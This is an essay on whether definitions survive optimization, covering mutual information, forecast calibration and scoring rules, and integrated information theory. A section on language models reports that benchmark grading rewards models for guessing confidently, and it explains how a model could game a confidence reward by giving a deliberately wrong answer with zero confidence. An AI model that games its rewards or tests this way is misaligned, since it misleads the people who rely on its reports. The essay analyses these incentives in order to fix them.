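Wentworth calls a definition that holds up in this way a *True Name*, meaning a mathematical formulation that still works as intended under a lot of optimization. He offers mutual information as proof that True Names exist, contrary to the common view that every measure is an imperfect proxy and must eventually fail. He is interested in AI systems trained on human judgments of what is good, which may learn to produce things that merely look good. He thinks that avoiding this will require True Names for concepts such as human values, goals and optimization.

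He also describes Goodhart's law as a failure to generalize, which suggests looking for a True Name by trying to abstract the same formula from many instances of a concept. The real test is whether both proof and experiment show that anything satisfying the formula also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that robustness to optimization is a consequence of having found a True Name, not what makes it one. Similarly, being hard to push is a consequence of inertia but a poor definition of it. Wentworth basically agreed, though he thought robustness might be a sufficient condition. If it is, a formula that withstands optimization is a True Name, but passing that test doesn't explain why the formula is robust, and nobody can use the test to choose a formula before trying it.

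### Reasons that single out one definition

An earlier essay, Wentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, suggests how to pick one. In its invented story, the statistician Karl Pearson proposes squared correlation as a measure of how much information one variable contains about another. The measure is easy to calculate and has sensible properties. It is symmetric between the two variables, 0 if there is no information, and 1 if each variable reveals everything about the other. Bell Telephone uses it to design secure equipment for the military, and a few years later a colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages.

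Wentworth argues that many other measures fit these properties equally well. For example, one could raise e to the power of each variable and then take the squared correlation. For X and X² in the example above, that measure is about 0.07, while ordinary squared correlation is 0. Pearson's reasons don't favour either measure, so there was little basis for expecting the one he chose to match the intuitive concept in new situations.

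Shannon justified mutual information as the number of bits a sender saves if the receiver already knows Y. This determines the formula, apart from a few approximations. Wentworth compares reasons to equations and definitions to their solutions, an analogy he credits to Adam Shimi. Picking one of many solutions is arbitrary, but if there is exactly one, any further property people expect of the concept must either hold for that solution or be a mistake in their intuition. When a reader asked why there should be only one right measure, Wentworth replied that reasons may legitimately pick out a set of definitions, provided that the set matches the intuitive concept.

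The argument gets some support from the fact that Shannon's formula works against adversaries, even though his reason for it concerned only the resources needed to send messages. But uniqueness can't be the whole explanation, because any measure that is zero only for independent signals would work just as well for requiring that nothing leaks. There are many such measures, including the square of mutual information. Pearson's first property was that no information implies zero correlation. The engineers needed zero to imply no information, which correlation doesn't guarantee. Choosing Shannon's formula in particular matters only once some leakage is unavoidable and people have to measure how much.

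Shannon's mutual information counts bits for a receiver with unlimited computing power. A cryptographic hash turns a number into a code that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. By Shannon's measure, publishing the hash of a long random number reveals a lot about the number, although no adversary could use it. Overstating the leak is harmless in a security requirement, because it can only make the engineers too cautious.

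### Channels outside the model

The guarantee covers only the variables that the engineers put into the formula. Suppose a device has a secret key bit, and its power consumption at any moment is randomly high or low with equal probability. The device emits a radio pulse exactly when the key bit is 1 and consumption is low, or the key bit is 0 and consumption is high. The radio signal alone has zero mutual information with the key bit, and so does the power consumption alone, but an adversary who records both can work out the key bit.

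Engineers who think of both channels can deal with this by letting Y stand for everything the adversary observes together. They can't include a channel they haven't thought of, such as vibration or magnetic coupling between two components. Such a channel resembles an unmentioned feature in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the definition places no limit on it.

Bell Telephone had a real failure of this sort. During the Second World War, it supplied the US Army with a machine that combined messages with one-time tapes, which are strips of random characters that operators use once and discard. If the characters are truly random and stay secret, the encrypted message is independent of the original, so the two have zero mutual information. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of encryption, Bell engineers noticed in 1943 that a working machine caused small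 spikes on a nearby oscilloscope, and that the unencrypted text could be read from them. Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST* recounts that the sceptical military challenged the engineers to prove the threat, which they set out to do from across the street from an Army cryptography centre in New York. Bell chose the wrong definition in Wentworth's invented story, whereas the real machine met the right definition for the channel its designers had in mind but leaked through another.

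### Zero within a tolerance

A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* also objected that no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with its surroundings, and that no finite set of measurements could confirm it if one did. Wentworth answered that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. Suppose a score is within a small ε of the true value for every option in the search space. The highest-scoring option can then be at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the score may overrate the winner by ε and underrate the best option by ε. Optimization can therefore do serious damage only if the score is far off for some option.

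Pinsker's inequality gives a similar bound for leaks. If a reading's mutual information with the secret is a millionth of a bit, no analysis of that reading can raise the adversary's chance of guessing the secret by more than 0.0006. But a million such readings with independent noise can together leak up to one bit, so engineers have to set the tolerance for the whole life of the secret.

Showing that a device is within its tolerance is harder. Suppose someone flips two fair coins three times each and both come up heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, but an estimate that treats these frequencies as the true probabilities would put their mutual information at 0.918 bits. Larger samples reduce this error, but estimation remains very difficult for signals with many components. As Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation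 Learning*, machine learning researchers usually use a lower bound instead. Security requires an upper bound, because the leak can be large even when a lower bound is near zero.

Wentworth thinks engineers can argue from the design instead. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, yet programmers routinely write programs that do. The comparison is fair for a device that people understand well. For example, a thick enough lead wall will reduce a radio signal to whatever level they require. The comparison would be much less reassuring if an automated search chose the design by its estimated leakage, because the search would favour designs whose leaks the estimator misses. The data processing inequality protects a finished device against an adversary's search, but it doesn't prevent the design search from exploiting the estimator's errors.

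### Mutual information as a definition of knowledge

People in security want as little mutual information as possible, but people in other fields have tried treating it as something to increase. They have used it to define knowledge, to measure how good a representation of data is and, in a quantity called empowerment, to measure an agent's influence.

Alex Flint's *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021) is a series of essays on what it means physically for knowledge to build up in a region of a closed system. The essay "Knowledge is not just mutual information" considers a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find a certain object and then stores the object's position. Over many trials with the object in different places, the computer's memory would have high mutual information with the object's position, which seems right. But light from the object also strikes the computer's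 metal case and alters it at the microscopic level. The case then has high mutual information with the object's position too, and few people would say that it knows where the object is.

Flint's other counterexample is a computer that uses an electron microscope to map its own circuits. The computer is plainly learning something, but mapping the circuits does not increase its mutual information with itself, which always equals its entropy. Flint concludes that mutual information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it ignores whether anyone can access and use the information. Even perfectly accessible bits differ in usefulness. For a random whole number from 1 to 10, learning whether it is even provides one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5, but only the second is much help to someone who needs to know roughly how large the number is.

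Some readers defended the definition. One argued that the case does contain knowledge, at a very fine level of description, and that someone could in principle extract it. Another pointed out that the case's microscopic state also depends on many other influences, so an observer who is uncertain about those would find less mutual information than Flint supposes. These replies make mutual information more plausible as a measure of the traces that events leave behind, but not as a measure of what a system can act on, which was Flint's concern. He then examined definitions based on digital abstraction layers and on whether information leads to action, and found counterexamples to those too.

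The computer case is a failure of description, even without optimization. Optimization would make the problem worse, because a machine built to maximize its mutual information with its surroundings could succeed by recording the positions of dust grains in a form that nobody can read.

### Mutual information as a definition of a good representation

Machine learning researchers have optimized mutual information to learn representations. A representation is a list of numbers that a program, the encoder, computes from an input such as an image. A good one makes later tasks easier, such as training a simple classifier to recognize what is in the image from few labelled examples. The InfoMax principle, which Ralph Linsker proposed in 1988, is to choose the representation that has the most mutual information with the input, possibly subject to constraints.

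An encoder can scramble its input badly and still preserve everything about it, as long as the input can be reconstructed exactly from the output. Preserving as much as possible about the input is therefore not enough to make a representation good, although it sounds like a reasonable requirement. Tschannen and colleagues give the example of a PNG file, which stores an image without loss. A simple classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels.

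Tschannen and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They cut each image in half and trained one encoder on the top halves and another on the bottom halves to maximize an estimate of the mutual information between the two outputs. Then they checked how well a linear classifier could recognize the digit from the encoded top half. On raw pixels, such a classifier is right about 85 per cent of the time. In one experiment, they used only invertible encoders, for which the true mutual information is always at its maximum. Training still improved accuracy, so the improvement can't have come from an increase in mutual information. They also trained an invertible encoder to make the digits harder for the classifier to recognize. The classifier became less accurate than it was on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum.

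They also found that measuring mutual information more accurately could make the representations worse. The estimate depends on a second program, the critic, whose task is to distinguish matching halves from mismatched ones. More powerful critics allow tighter estimates, but simpler critics led to better representations. Tschannen and colleagues concluded that the practical success of these methods depends more on the design of the encoders and estimators than on mutual information. One method they discuss is Deep InfoMax. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) had reported in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* that it outperformed several popular alternatives, and stressed that it works much better when the objective accounts for local structure in the image.

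*Deep Sufficient Representation Learning via Mutual Information* (2022) still maximizes mutual information, with the representation compared to a known target, such as the label to be predicted, instead of the input. This addresses relevance, because details unrelated to the target no longer count. But an invertible scrambling of the input also preserves all the input's information about the target, so something besides this objective has to ensure that the representation is easy to use.

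Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, which is exactly what a security engineer wants. A useful encoder maximizes it, but so does every useless scrambling of the same data. Whether a definition is robust under optimization therefore depends on its role, the optimizer and the search space, and a formula that works in one role has to be checked again before it is used in another.

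## Calibration as a definition of good forecasting

If a forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance of rain and it rains, nobody can tell from that day alone whether she was wrong. To judge her probabilities, people have to look at many forecasts together, and they often check for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

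The *calibration score* measures how far a forecaster is from perfect calibration. Days are grouped by forecast, and the score is the squared difference between each group's forecast and its actual frequency of rain, averaged over all days. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. If it rained on 40 per cent of the days in the 70 per cent group, every day in that group contributes 0.3² = 0.09.

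Calibration describes good forecasters well. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that anyone who reports the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated, whatever process generates the outcomes. Bad forecasters are often badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes figures from Philip Tetlock's study of pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 per cent probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak scenarios that came true 12 per cent of the time. We don't need to know the true probability of any event to see that these pundits were overconfident.

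A forecaster who aims only at calibration can achieve it without being useful. Suppose that wet and dry days alternate. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare a forecaster who says 100 per cent before every wet day and 0 per cent before every dry day with one who says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. A third forecaster might say 75 per cent before every wet day and 25 per cent before every dry day. Her listeners could tell exactly which days would be wet, yet her calibration score would be 0.0625, worse than the score of 0 for always saying 50 per cent.

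### Calibration on any sequence

A forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is calibrated only if about half the days are wet. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who may choose her forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days, without knowing what proportion will be wet.

A forecaster who uses no randomness cannot guarantee calibration. Someone who knew her method and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she was about to give a chance of rain below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. Each group of days with the same forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points. According to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008), Kakade and Foster found that she can prevent this by computing a forecast with a fixed method and then rounding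 it slightly up or down at random.

The simplest proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker", who chooses the weather, remembers everything that has happened and tries to make her forecasts miscalibrated. Hart first proposed the argument in 1995 and sets it out in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022).

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. She could then work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent.
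2. On days when she said 70 per cent, the true probability would be between 65 and 75 per cent. Over enough such days, the actual frequency of rain would probably be within 5 points of that range, so her forecast would be off by at most 10 points.
3. Every strategy of the rainmaker therefore has a reply that is nearly calibrated.
4. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if every strategy in a finite game of this kind has a good enough reply, then some single randomized strategy is good enough against all of them.

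The last step is surprising because this form of inference isn't generally valid. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but it doesn't follow that someone is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomize. Hart recalls that journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because editors thought the result "cannot be true", and the paper appeared seven years after the technical report. He also calculates that after N³ days, the expected distance between the forecaster's forecasts and the frequencies of rain is at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an average error of 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 point.

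The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists but does not construct one. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a strategy for a weaker test that is simple enough to follow by hand. The test requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of her forecasts minus the number of wet days. She forecasts 100 per cent if the total is negative, 0 per cent if it is positive and 50 per cent if it is zero. The total never gets further from zero than 0.5, so after 1,000 days her average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the frequency of rain.

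If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, this forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain for the first day, 100 per cent for the dry second day, 0 per cent for the wet third day, and so on. From the second day on she is certain and always wrong, but she still passes this test. She would fail a calibration test, because it never rains when she says 100 per cent. This suggests that a stricter test than calibration might catch the forecasters who know how to pass calibration tests.

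### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Checking calibration on selected days makes it a stricter test. In an example from Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, two dry days always follow two wet ones and vice versa. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days separately. But a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry days will find that it rains on all of them. Such checks don't solve the problem, because Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a randomizing forecaster can eventually satisfy every check that a computer program could carry out, all at the same time.

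Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a much more general result. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and is unlikely to reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can produce forecasts that will probably pass, whatever the weather does. The proof again uses a minimax theorem, and it relies on the requirement that protects honest experts. Because of that requirement, a forecaster who knew how the weather was generated could probably pass by reporting the true probabilities. So there is a good reply to every possible weather process, and hence one randomized strategy that works against all of them.

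Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, imagine a contract that pays an expert for a theory but imposes a penalty larger than the payment if a test later rejects the theory. The contract is meant to attract informed experts and deter uninformed ones. With a test like calibration, an uninformed expert can be almost certain of passing, so both kinds will sign.

Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2008 that an ignorant expert can pass any test that rarely rejects the truth and uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. Their 2009 test avoids this problem because it requires the expert to state a complete theory in advance, with a probability of rain after every possible history. The tester can then also use predictions about weather that has not occurred, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". Whatever random method an ignorant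 expert uses to choose a theory, there are sequences of outcomes on which the test is certain to reject it.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the weather comes from one of a finite list of processes, an expert who knows the list but not which process is real can still pass almost every time. Foster and Vohra note that a related test, which can reject a theory after finitely many days, may take an extremely long time to do so. Few real forecasters provide a complete theory anyway, since most announce one number at a time.

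The impossibility results also have limits. They assume that the forecaster can carry out the strategy, which may need far more computation than the test itself. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that treats the record of outcomes as a number followed by its factors. To pass it, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Testing several forecasters together also helps. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster remains calibrated on the days when a rival gives a particular forecast, and they showed that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass this check without knowing the rival's forecasts in advance.

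### Scoring rules that make honesty optimal

A simpler repair is to score the forecasts differently. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0 and averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. The Brier score equals the calibration score plus a *refinement score*, which measures how mixed the weather is among days with the same forecast. The scores for alternating wet and dry days are as follows.

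| Forecast before wet days | Forecast before dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Refinement would be just as bad a goal as calibration. The forecaster in the last row is always wrong but has a perfect refinement score, as does anyone who never says the same number twice, because each group then contains a single day. But both strategies raise the calibration score, and saying 50 per cent every day raises the refinement score, so none of the three does well on the Brier score, which is the sum of the two. Foster and Hart conclude that people should test expertise with the Brier score instead of calibration alone. They also show that a forecaster can remove her calibration error without losing what she knows. If she replaces each forecast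 with the frequency of rain on earlier days when she made the same forecast, her Brier score falls in the long run by at least the amount of her original calibration score.

The Brier score is an example of a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports q. Her expected squared error is

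0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

This is smallest when q is 0.7. If the tester used the absolute error instead, the expected error would be

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q

which keeps falling until q reaches 1.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Familiar cases give little reason to prefer one rule over the other. Both give 0 to a forecaster who was certain and right and 1 to a forecaster who was certain and wrong, and on any given day both give the better score to whoever was closer to the outcome. The difference appears only when a forecaster chooses her reports to get a good score, because the absolute error then rewards exaggeration.

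Proper scoring rules are still subject to Sandroni's theorem. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect if each day's weather is like a fair coin toss, but it is a poor score if wet and dry days alternate. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the forecaster knows anything. For this reason, Foster and Vohra recommend proper scoring rules for comparing forecasters but not for validating a single one.

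### Scores for language models

Language models state falsehoods with confidence, perhaps partly because developers grade them with a rule that rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem of models making things up to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. This stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities, but a calibrated model can still make things up. If the text contains no clue to someone's birthday, the model spreads its probability over many dates, so when it has to write one, it will usually be wrong. They prove that, roughly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear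 only once, a calibrated model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never make this mistake, but its probabilities wouldn't match those in the text.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined were graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false statement.

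Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for the middle case, but that doesn't follow from its formula.) With a threshold of 0.5, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of about −0.99, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Stating the threshold matters because the best amount of caution depends on the penalty, and a model can't adapt to a penalty it has no way of knowing.

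In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a version of this work published in Nature, Kalai and colleagues call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. They suggest adapting existing tests in this way because tests designed specifically to detect hallucinations rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about.

A penalty of this kind shows only whether a model's confidence is above the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence in each answer as a number, q. The model gets one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong, minus the squared error of its confidence, so its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

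Without the point for being right, the reward would consist only of the squared-error penalty, and the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence in it. A weather forecaster can't do this because she doesn't choose what she forecasts. With the full reward, a model that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

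Not every proper scoring rule would work here. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50 per cent confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher whenever the best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a rule with a bounded penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also stresses this point in its account of their method.

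They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of these paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They rewarded a second copy of the model only for right answers.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
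|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that was right 63 per cent of the time and always claimed to be certain would produce the figures in the first row. The second row shows much better calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. A similar experiment on a set of maths problems reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

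But the drop in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates what the model learned about its own knowledge. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and reported 62.1 per cent confidence in every answer would have no calibration error, like the forecaster who always says 50 per cent. Its Brier score would be 0.235, and the trained model's 0.21 is only a little better. The trained model did learn something, because when a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, it is more confident in the right one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the copy trained on correctness alone.

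The improvement also carried over only partly to new questions. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.46 for the model trained on correctness, 0.40 for the original model and 0.21 for the model trained with the new reward. The proof that honesty gets the highest reward describes the best possible model, but it doesn't ensure that training will produce that model or that its honesty will extend to unfamiliar questions.

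### Forecasts that influence the event

A proper scoring rule gives even a perfect optimizer a reason to report honestly only if its report doesn't affect the outcome. Forecasts that affect the outcome are called performative, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) is about how to keep them honest.

Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the probability q that a bank will fail. Customers who read a high number withdraw their money, so the actual probability of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. Only one forecast is accurate once people have read it, namely 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The forecaster's expected squared error works out as

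0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q²

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q is 0.5, so the accurate forecast is the worst one she could publish. She does best by saying either 0, which gives the bank a 20 per cent chance of failing, or 1, which gives it an 80 per cent chance. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 points, but they make the outcome easier to predict. The expected error is 0.20 whether she calms the customers or starts a run on the bank.

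Requiring forecasts to be accurate wouldn't remove the incentive. If the forecast influenced the bank so strongly that its probability of failure became exactly the forecast q, every forecast would be accurate. The forecaster would still get her best score by saying 0 or 1, because the bank's fate would then be certain.

For ordinary forecasts, the Brier score is robust because no report has a better expected score than an honest one. The forecaster can only choose what to report, and her choice doesn't affect the weather. Once she can affect the event, she can also improve her score by changing the world, and the proof that honesty is best no longer applies. A tester could restore the guarantee by keeping each forecast sealed until the outcome is known, but then nobody could use the forecast to prepare.

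## Integrated information as a definition of consciousness

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, equates the amount of consciousness in a system with a quantity called phi (Φ). Phi measures how much the parts of the system jointly determine beyond what they determine separately. A simple circuit can apparently score higher on this measure than a human brain.

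In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for simple systems that make phi large. He did the work of an optimizer told to maximize phi, and a critic can do the same with any definition that is exact enough to calculate with.

### What phi measures

The theory starts from claims about experience that its proponents consider self-evident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* lists five, each with a matching physical requirement. The first of the two most relevant here is that experience is integrated. A person who looks at a cue ball sees one white, round thing, not whiteness and roundness separately, so the parts of a conscious system must affect one another. The second is that experience has definite borders, so where systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. According to the theory, a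 group of people in conversation therefore has no mind of its own, since the connections within each brain are much stronger than those between people.

Proponents have revised the formula for phi several times. Aaronson used a simplified version that is enough to follow the dispute. It applies to a system of n parts, each with a value that is updated at every step according to a fixed rule. The parts are divided into two groups, A and B.

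1. Keep B's values as they are, choose A's values at random and let the system take one step. The entropy of B's new values is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B).
2. Do the same in the other direction to get EI(B→A).
3. Add the two to get Φ(A, B).
4. Repeat this for every possible division and find the one for which Φ(A, B), divided by the number of parts in the smaller group, is lowest. Phi is the value of Φ(A, B) for that division.

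EI(A→B) is the mutual information between A's random values and B's new ones. Two switches that each copy the other's last position have a phi of 2 bits, one bit in each direction. If each switch copies only its own position, phi is 0. Without the adjustment for size in step 4, the weakest division would often be one that splits off a single part, because a single part can't exchange much information with anything.

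The theory's proponents say phi agrees with what people already believe about consciousness. In dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, activity in the cortex becomes either more local or more repetitive, and both changes lower phi. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex 16 billion, but people who lose the cerebellum remain conscious. The theory's explanation is that the cerebellum has few connections between neighbouring modules. The light sensors in a digital camera don't affect one another, so together they have a phi of 0 however detailed the picture is. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, add that heaps of sand and networks without feedback are not conscious, and that digital computers would experience next to nothing even if they simulated a human brain.

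Some of this agreement is less exact than it sounds, because the comparisons between waking and sleeping brains use approximations of phi. Nobody can calculate phi exactly for a brain, since even a worm's 302 neurons can be divided into parts in about 10^467 ways, according to a figure quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Aaronson's search for a high score

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson expects a definition of consciousness to classify humans, dogs and horses as conscious, and rocks, livers and existing computers as not conscious or barely so. It need not explain why consciousness exists. He regards these cases as almost the only available test, because nobody can directly observe consciousness in other things. He doesn't mind if a thermostat scores slightly above zero, but he wants to know whether something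 plainly unconscious could have an enormous phi.

For phi to be large, the two sides must depend heavily on each other wherever one cuts the system. Aaronson knew of a calculation with this property. It treats a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. The multipliers form a Vandermonde matrix, which has i^(j−1) in row i and column j. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number p. With a suitable p, any selection of rows and columns passes on as much information as its size allows, so for every division

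EI(A→B) = EI(B→A) = min(|A|, |B|) × log₂ p

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of parts in the two groups. No system of this size could do better.

The definition does not give a single value of phi when the score is perfect. After the adjustment for size, every division scores 2 log₂ p, so all of them tie for weakest, and phi could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. Aaronson broke the tie by using only the first half of the matrix's rows, each of them twice. For example, with four cells and p = 11, cells 1 and 2 both change to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and cells 3 and 4 both change to x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄.

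| Division | Φ(A, B) in bits | Divided by size of smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 and 2 from cells 3 and 4 | 6.92 | 3.46 |
| Cells 1 and 3 from cells 2 and 4 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| Cells 1 and 4 from cells 2 and 3 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| Any one cell from the other three | 6.92 | 6.92 |

The weakest division keeps the identical cells together, which makes phi 6.92 bits, half of the 13.84 bits that the four cells can hold. For n cells, phi is (n/2) log₂ p. Aaronson calculated that the phi of a system with about 10^14 cells, which he thought existing computers could manage, would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain.

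Repeating rows halves the dependence between the two sides, but it also gives the system a definite and very large phi. This made Aaronson suspect that the definition was fragile, but he mainly objected that the device only evaluates a polynomial. CD and DVD players use similar calculations, called Reed-Solomon codes, to correct reading errors. These codes work well because every group of outputs depends on every group of inputs, and people don't take that dependence as a sign that a DVD player is conscious.

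A physical machine could hardly connect every cell to billions of others, but Aaronson pointed out that sparse networks called expander graphs also integrate information well. Each node may have only three connections, but any group of nodes on one side connects to a noticeably larger group on the other side, or to all of it. Some error-correcting codes use such networks. Aaronson didn't prove that any particular sparse code has a large phi, but he was confident that someone could construct one that does. He answered the objection that his device had no feedback by saying that each output could be fed back in as the next input.

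### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi wrote a 14-page reply, which Aaronson shared and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that Aaronson hadn't used the latest version of phi, but didn't base his defence on that. He agreed that a large expander made of XOR gates, which output 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1, would be conscious. He then offered a simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates connected only to their neighbours. By his account, it doesn't matter whether the gates are on or off, so the grid could be conscious while every gate stays at 0.

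In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates, the weakest division runs down the middle. Each of the 1,000 gates bordering the cut on either side depends on one gate across it, so phi is about 2,000 bits. A straight line of gates has a phi of about 2 bits whatever its length, because a cut in the middle separates only one pair of neighbours. Phi in a grid grows only with the square root of the number of gates. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, points out that a large enough grid would still have a higher phi than a human brain, and asks whether it would then be to humans as humans are to bacteria.

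In *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Pruss describes an even stranger system with high phi. It has two layers of cells, all at 0, and each cell in the upper layer computes the logical OR of the cell below it and that cell's neighbours. Pruss sketches a proof that phi grows at least in proportion to the width of the layers. However, the system lacks the feedback that the full theory requires, so it counts against Aaronson's simplified formula but not against the full theory.

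Tononi's defence was partly that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He thought a theory should instead be tested against established facts, such as the cortex being necessary for consciousness and the cerebellum not. He also tried to make a conscious grid seem less absurd. Someone looking at a blank wall is aware of many locations and of which are near, far, above or below one another. He argued that something physical must account for this structure, and that a grid has the right connections to do so.

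Aaronson replied that a rope also looks structured, with its points in a definite order, yet under the theory a line of gates is not conscious. A commenter suggested a more charitable reading based on the brain, where many structures that seem to be involved in consciousness resemble two-dimensional grids and perhaps none resemble lines. That would be some reason to think that grids contribute to consciousness inside a brain, but not that a grid is conscious by itself.

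Aaronson also accused Tononi of relying on intuition when it suited the theory. Tononi assumed that the cerebellum isn't conscious and counted the theory's agreement as a success, although the cerebellum might have a consciousness of its own that nobody can report. By the same reasoning, Aaronson argued, he could assume that a grid of gates isn't conscious and count the theory's disagreement as a failure. Another commenter objected that the two cases differ, because patients without a cerebellum can tell us that they are still conscious. Their reports are evidence about where their own consciousness comes from. But as Aaronson answered, the reports support the theory's claim that the cerebellum itself isn't conscious only if we also treat the lack of any sign of consciousness as evidence of its absence, and the grid shows no sign of it either.

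Aaronson also did not see how the theory's starting points lead to phi. They don't explain why one should divide a system into two groups rather than three, or how to adjust for unequal groups, and the repeated revisions to phi suggest that they allow more than one formula. A derivation like Shannon's for mutual information would have given people a reason to trust phi's values for unfamiliar systems.

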